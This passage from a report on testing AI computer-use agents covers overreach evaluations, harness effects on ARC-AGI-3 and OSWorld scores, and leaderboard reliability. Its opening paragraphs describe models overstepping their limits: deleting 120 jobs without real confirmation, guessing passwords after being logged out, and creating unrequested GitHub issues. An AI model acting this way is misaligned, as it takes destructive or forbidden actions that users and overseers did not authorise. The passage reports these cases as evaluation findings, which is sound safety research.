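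Anthropic tests for overreach by making ordinary desktop tasks impossible. For example, it asks the model to label a GitHub issue that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem, but an overeager one might create a new issue and label it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 overreached less often than every earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged initiative.

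Opus 5 took fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic, but it could still find a reason to break a rule. In one simulated session, it was reminded to get explicit confirmation before deleting anything, but it treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. In a separate evaluation, an early version guessed common passwords after a service accidentally logged it out. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored from its internal use of the model, which included some evaluations. That rate is low, but a long task can involve hundreds of responses, and a single deletion can do serious damage.

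Sometimes the user's request is harmful. In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 helped with some kinds of misuse in graphical programs that it rarely or never helped with in a text chat. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that standard safety training is "likely less effective in GUI settings". Opus 4.8 later refused 81.7% of harmful computer tasks in Anthropic's test, and Opus 5 refused 93.8%.

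### Is computer use largely solved?

AI companies increasingly present computer use as a finished skill. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, calls it one of the model's "hallmark features", and OpenAI says the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar.

There is a good case for this view. On short desktop tasks, the best agents' failure rate is only slightly higher than faulty tasks alone would cause, and GPT-6 Astra gets nearly the same results every time. On long workflows, which looked out of reach in June, the best published success rate had roughly doubled by September. Anthropic's latest partial score, 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, is higher again. The strict success rate may also be unfair to agents, since people would surely miss some of the 27 checkpoints too, and the main results for OSWorld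 2.0 include no human score for comparison. OS-Marathon's human testers fell well short of perfect scores on much shorter jobs.

Anthropic's published comparison gives only a partial-credit score for Fable 5.2, but we can roughly estimate how many tasks it finished. If it averaged 62% on its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did on OSWorld 2.0, it completed about 72% of all tasks in full. If it averaged 75%, it completed about 57%. Either would be a large improvement on 20.6%, but a user would still get an incomplete or incorrect result about 28% to 43% of the time, and many of those results would look finished.

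"Largely solved" therefore fairly describes short tasks on familiar software, where mistakes are easy to see and undo, but not yet long jobs that an agent does alone, especially if it reads text from strangers or can delete things. Someone who hands an expense claim to an agent still has to read it before sending it, and none of these benchmarks measures how long that takes.

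## Should vendor and research systems be tested in the same harness?

A common harness gives every model the same prompt, tools and memory, which makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models. It can also leave much of a model's ability unmeasured. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that the benchmark's developers use for every company's models, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, not a desktop test, but it's the clearest measurement of this effect so far.

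Vendor and research systems can't always share a harness. An agentic framework such as Agent S3 is itself a harness, so moving its model into a common one would remove the part its developers built. Both kinds of system can still be tested on the same tasks and computer, with the same grader and the same limits on steps and spending.

### The case for one harness

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, wants to measure the model and not the people who build software around it. The Decoder reported that the foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard and gave every model the same system prompt. In a test with Duke University that supports this choice, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained a strategy for the first game that was useless in the second.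 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives its aim as testing whether systems can adapt without such task-specific optimisation.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, make the more practical argument that researchers should share testing infrastructure instead of rebuilding it for each paper. They looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models the group had chosen in the same harness, so readers couldn't compare most of the models fairly. Sharing infrastructure would also make results easier to repeat.

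### The case for the vendor's own harness

OpenAI makes the opposite case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI examined some of the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had a record of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

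OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long, a process it calls compaction. ChatGPT and Codex use both features. With both turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI recommends these settings to anyone comparing models, because they best match what its customers use.

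Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that this problem could grow. A company that sells both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness and adapt the harness to the model. A common harness would then understate the model's ability more with each generation. They call this speculation, and their data can't show that it has happened, although Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code.

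Shared infrastructure can also fail for only one vendor's model. Kapoor and colleagues sent requests to different vendors through one software library, which at first didn't support GPT-5's reasoning. Several harnesses also stopped working when OpenAI removed an option from its API. A tester who missed such a fault would have mistaken it for a weakness in the model.

Even OpenAI used a generic harness in its safety test of computer use, "for a fair comparison", and left out protections that its products normally add. That was sensible for comparing how the models behave, but it is also the foundation's main argument.

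### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the agent grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few inputs, such as directions, clicks or undo. The agent isn't told what the objects are or how to finish a level, so it has to discover the rules by experimenting and then use them on later levels. It earns credit only for completed levels, and less if it needs more actions than people did. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how the harness should present the grids, what the model should remember or which tools it gets. Memory matters a great deal because an agent that forgets a rule has to use more actions to rediscover it.

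The foundation's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the hidden reasoning as well, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each effort level on a set of games the foundation doesn't publish.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
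|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The widely quoted gap of 37.2 points is between the best results in each harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the adapter, probably because extra reasoning before each move partly makes up for forgetting the earlier reasoning. The foundation's policy is to run each setting once, so the 1.3-point difference between high and max effort in the adapter is no evidence that less effort is better.

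ARC Prize and OpenAI largely agree about the cause. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that it changed two settings to match real use and that neither targets the benchmark. ARC Prize says one harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the other measures how well a model performs with its provider's memory features. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it now publishes both results with separate labels.

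The adapter score seems fairer to compare with human players' scores, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. Astra did this well, inventing a compact shorthand for object positions and planned moves, but it still lost a third of the available score.

OpenAI's launch table mixed the two conditions. It listed Astra's 99.9% beside Standard-harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a large improvement.

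A similar mix-up had occurred in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The models used different harnesses, and Sol played the public games while Opus 5 played the unpublished ones. Even in the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the unpublished ones. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia also raised Opus 5's result, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

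François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, responded to OpenAI's July results by ruling out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer can use. He said that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. On a desktop benchmark, this rule would allow a harness to preserve a model's reasoning but not to include a list of what OSWorld's graders check.

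The ARC-AGI-3 gap would probably be smaller on short desktop tasks, because most of what an agent needs is visible on the screen and menus usually work as their labels suggest. Anthropic's harness correction, which fixed different faults, raised its OSWorld-Verified scores by only five or six points. Losing earlier reasoning would probably lower scores more on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent may need a fact it read hundreds of steps earlier.

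### How Anthropic traced a three-point gap

Two testers can use different harnesses and still find out why their scores differ. On Toolathlon-Verified, the public leaderboard gave Claude Opus 4.8 a lower score than Anthropic did, mostly because the leaderboard counted runs that left no record as failures. Such runs also explain most of the gap for Claude Sonnet 5, which the leaderboard scores at 71.6% and Anthropic at 74.7%.

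Eight of the leaderboard's 324 runs of Sonnet 5 produced no record. Leaving them out raises its score to 73.4% (232 successes in 316 runs), which still leaves 1.3 points. Anthropic attributes the rest to ordinary variation, and its own results allow a check. In three trials, Sonnet 5 completed 84.3% of tasks at least once and 65.7% every time, so 18.6% had mixed results. For a task with mixed results in three trials, the usual estimate of the variance of a single attempt is 1/3. The standard deviation of the three-trial average is therefore about

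√(0.186 × 1/3 / 324) ≈ 1.4 points,

and that of the difference between two such averages is about 2.0. A difference of 1.3 points is well within that range.

Anthropic could also rule out the graders as the cause. It had copied the benchmark's tasks, prompts and grading code exactly, then checked its copy against the benchmark's published run records for eight models. Similar records might explain why Opus 5 appears with two different scores on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard.

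### Can testers score models and harnesses separately?

The Princeton group tried to do this with its leaderboard. It standardised the machines, logging, cost tracking and grading, but let testers use different harnesses. The original study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000.

It is hard to choose a neutral harness. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing every model in just one of them would have favoured one company. The harness also had a large effect on cost. The leaderboard lists GPT-5 in SeeAct at 42.3% for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse at 40.0% for $1,577.

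A standard harness can also become outdated. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, no model scored above 51.1% in the benchmark's own harness. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% in a harness based on Claude Code, and 95.5% after the group corrected grading errors by hand. The group declared the benchmark solved. According to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website, the group has since stopped adding new models, so the leaderboard can't be used to compare the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

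Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data to find out which rankings would hold up under new conditions. They estimated how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models (V(M)), from models doing relatively better on certain tasks (V(MT)), from models suiting certain harnesses (V(MH)), and from everything else (V(E)). With t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

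V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MH)/h + V(E)/(t × h)].

A value of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. Adding tasks shrinks two of the unwanted terms but leaves V(MH)/h unchanged, so testers who use only one harness can't remove its influence with a longer benchmark.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models alone. The lowest figure for models, 0.148, was on Online-Mind2Web, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. If that figure assumes a single harness, the variance from the interaction between model and harness, V(MH), is about 5.5 times the variance between models, V(M), and a reliability of 0.75 would require about 17 harnesses. This estimate is very rough because the data for this benchmark include only two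 harnesses. The paper's separate estimate of agreement between rankings from different harnesses on this benchmark is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

Researchers disagree on whether the model or the harness matters more. Gundlach and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard and found that, after adjusting for cost, harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than models did. Hardy and colleagues didn't adjust for cost and found no clear difference between the two. Most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from easy tasks. Both groups found that changing the harness can reorder the models, which matters more for reading a leaderboard than whether the model or the harness has the larger effect.

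### Two models in two harnesses

A small crossed experiment, in which every model runs in every harness, can separate these effects. Suppose two vendors each sell a model and a harness, and a tester runs both models in both harnesses. Each combination attempts the same 200 desktop tasks three times, with a limit of 100 actions and $1 per task. The tester counts every click in a batch as an action and includes the cost of any extra model calls in the $1 limit. The scores in the table are invented.

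| | Harness P | Harness Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Model Q | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| Average | 74% | 69% | 71.5% |

The model's effect is the difference between the row averages, which puts Model Q one point ahead. The harness's effect is the difference between the column averages, which puts Harness P five points ahead. The interaction measures how much the benefit of a harness depends on the model. Moving from Harness Q to Harness P adds 18 points for Model P but takes away 8 from Model Q, so the interaction is

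(80 − 62) − (68 − 76) = 26 points.

If each score typically changes by about 1.2 points when the three runs are repeated, the standard deviation is 1.2 points for the model's effect and 2.4 for the interaction. The one-point lead could then easily be due to chance, but the interaction would be far too large for chance to explain.

A tester who used only Harness P would report that Model P leads by 12 points, while one who used only Harness Q would report that Model Q leads by 14. Both results would be correct, but neither would support a general claim about which model is better. If Model P had instead scored 80% in Harness P and 72% in Harness Q, and Model Q had scored 75% and 67%, Model P would lead by five points in both, and testing in either harness would have been enough. The tester has to run all four combinations of model and harness to find out whether the choice of harness changes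 the result.

To find out which model is more capable, a researcher should compare the models within each harness and report both differences, because the average alone would hide the reversal. To test a new harness, a researcher should hold the model fixed, as in the earlier framework comparisons using Claude Opus 4.5. In this example, the developer of Harness P could claim an 18-point gain over Harness Q, but only for Model P.

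Someone buying a finished product needs to compare Model P in Harness P (80%) with Model Q in Harness Q (76%). The other two scores are for combinations that nobody sells. Gundlach and colleagues similarly recommend testing in the harness people will actually use, or trying several and taking the best result to find out the most a system can do.

A company that plans to run a model in its own software is buying only the model, so it should test both models in that software. If the software works much like Harness Q, choosing the better finished product would leave the company with a model that completes 62% of its tasks instead of 76%.
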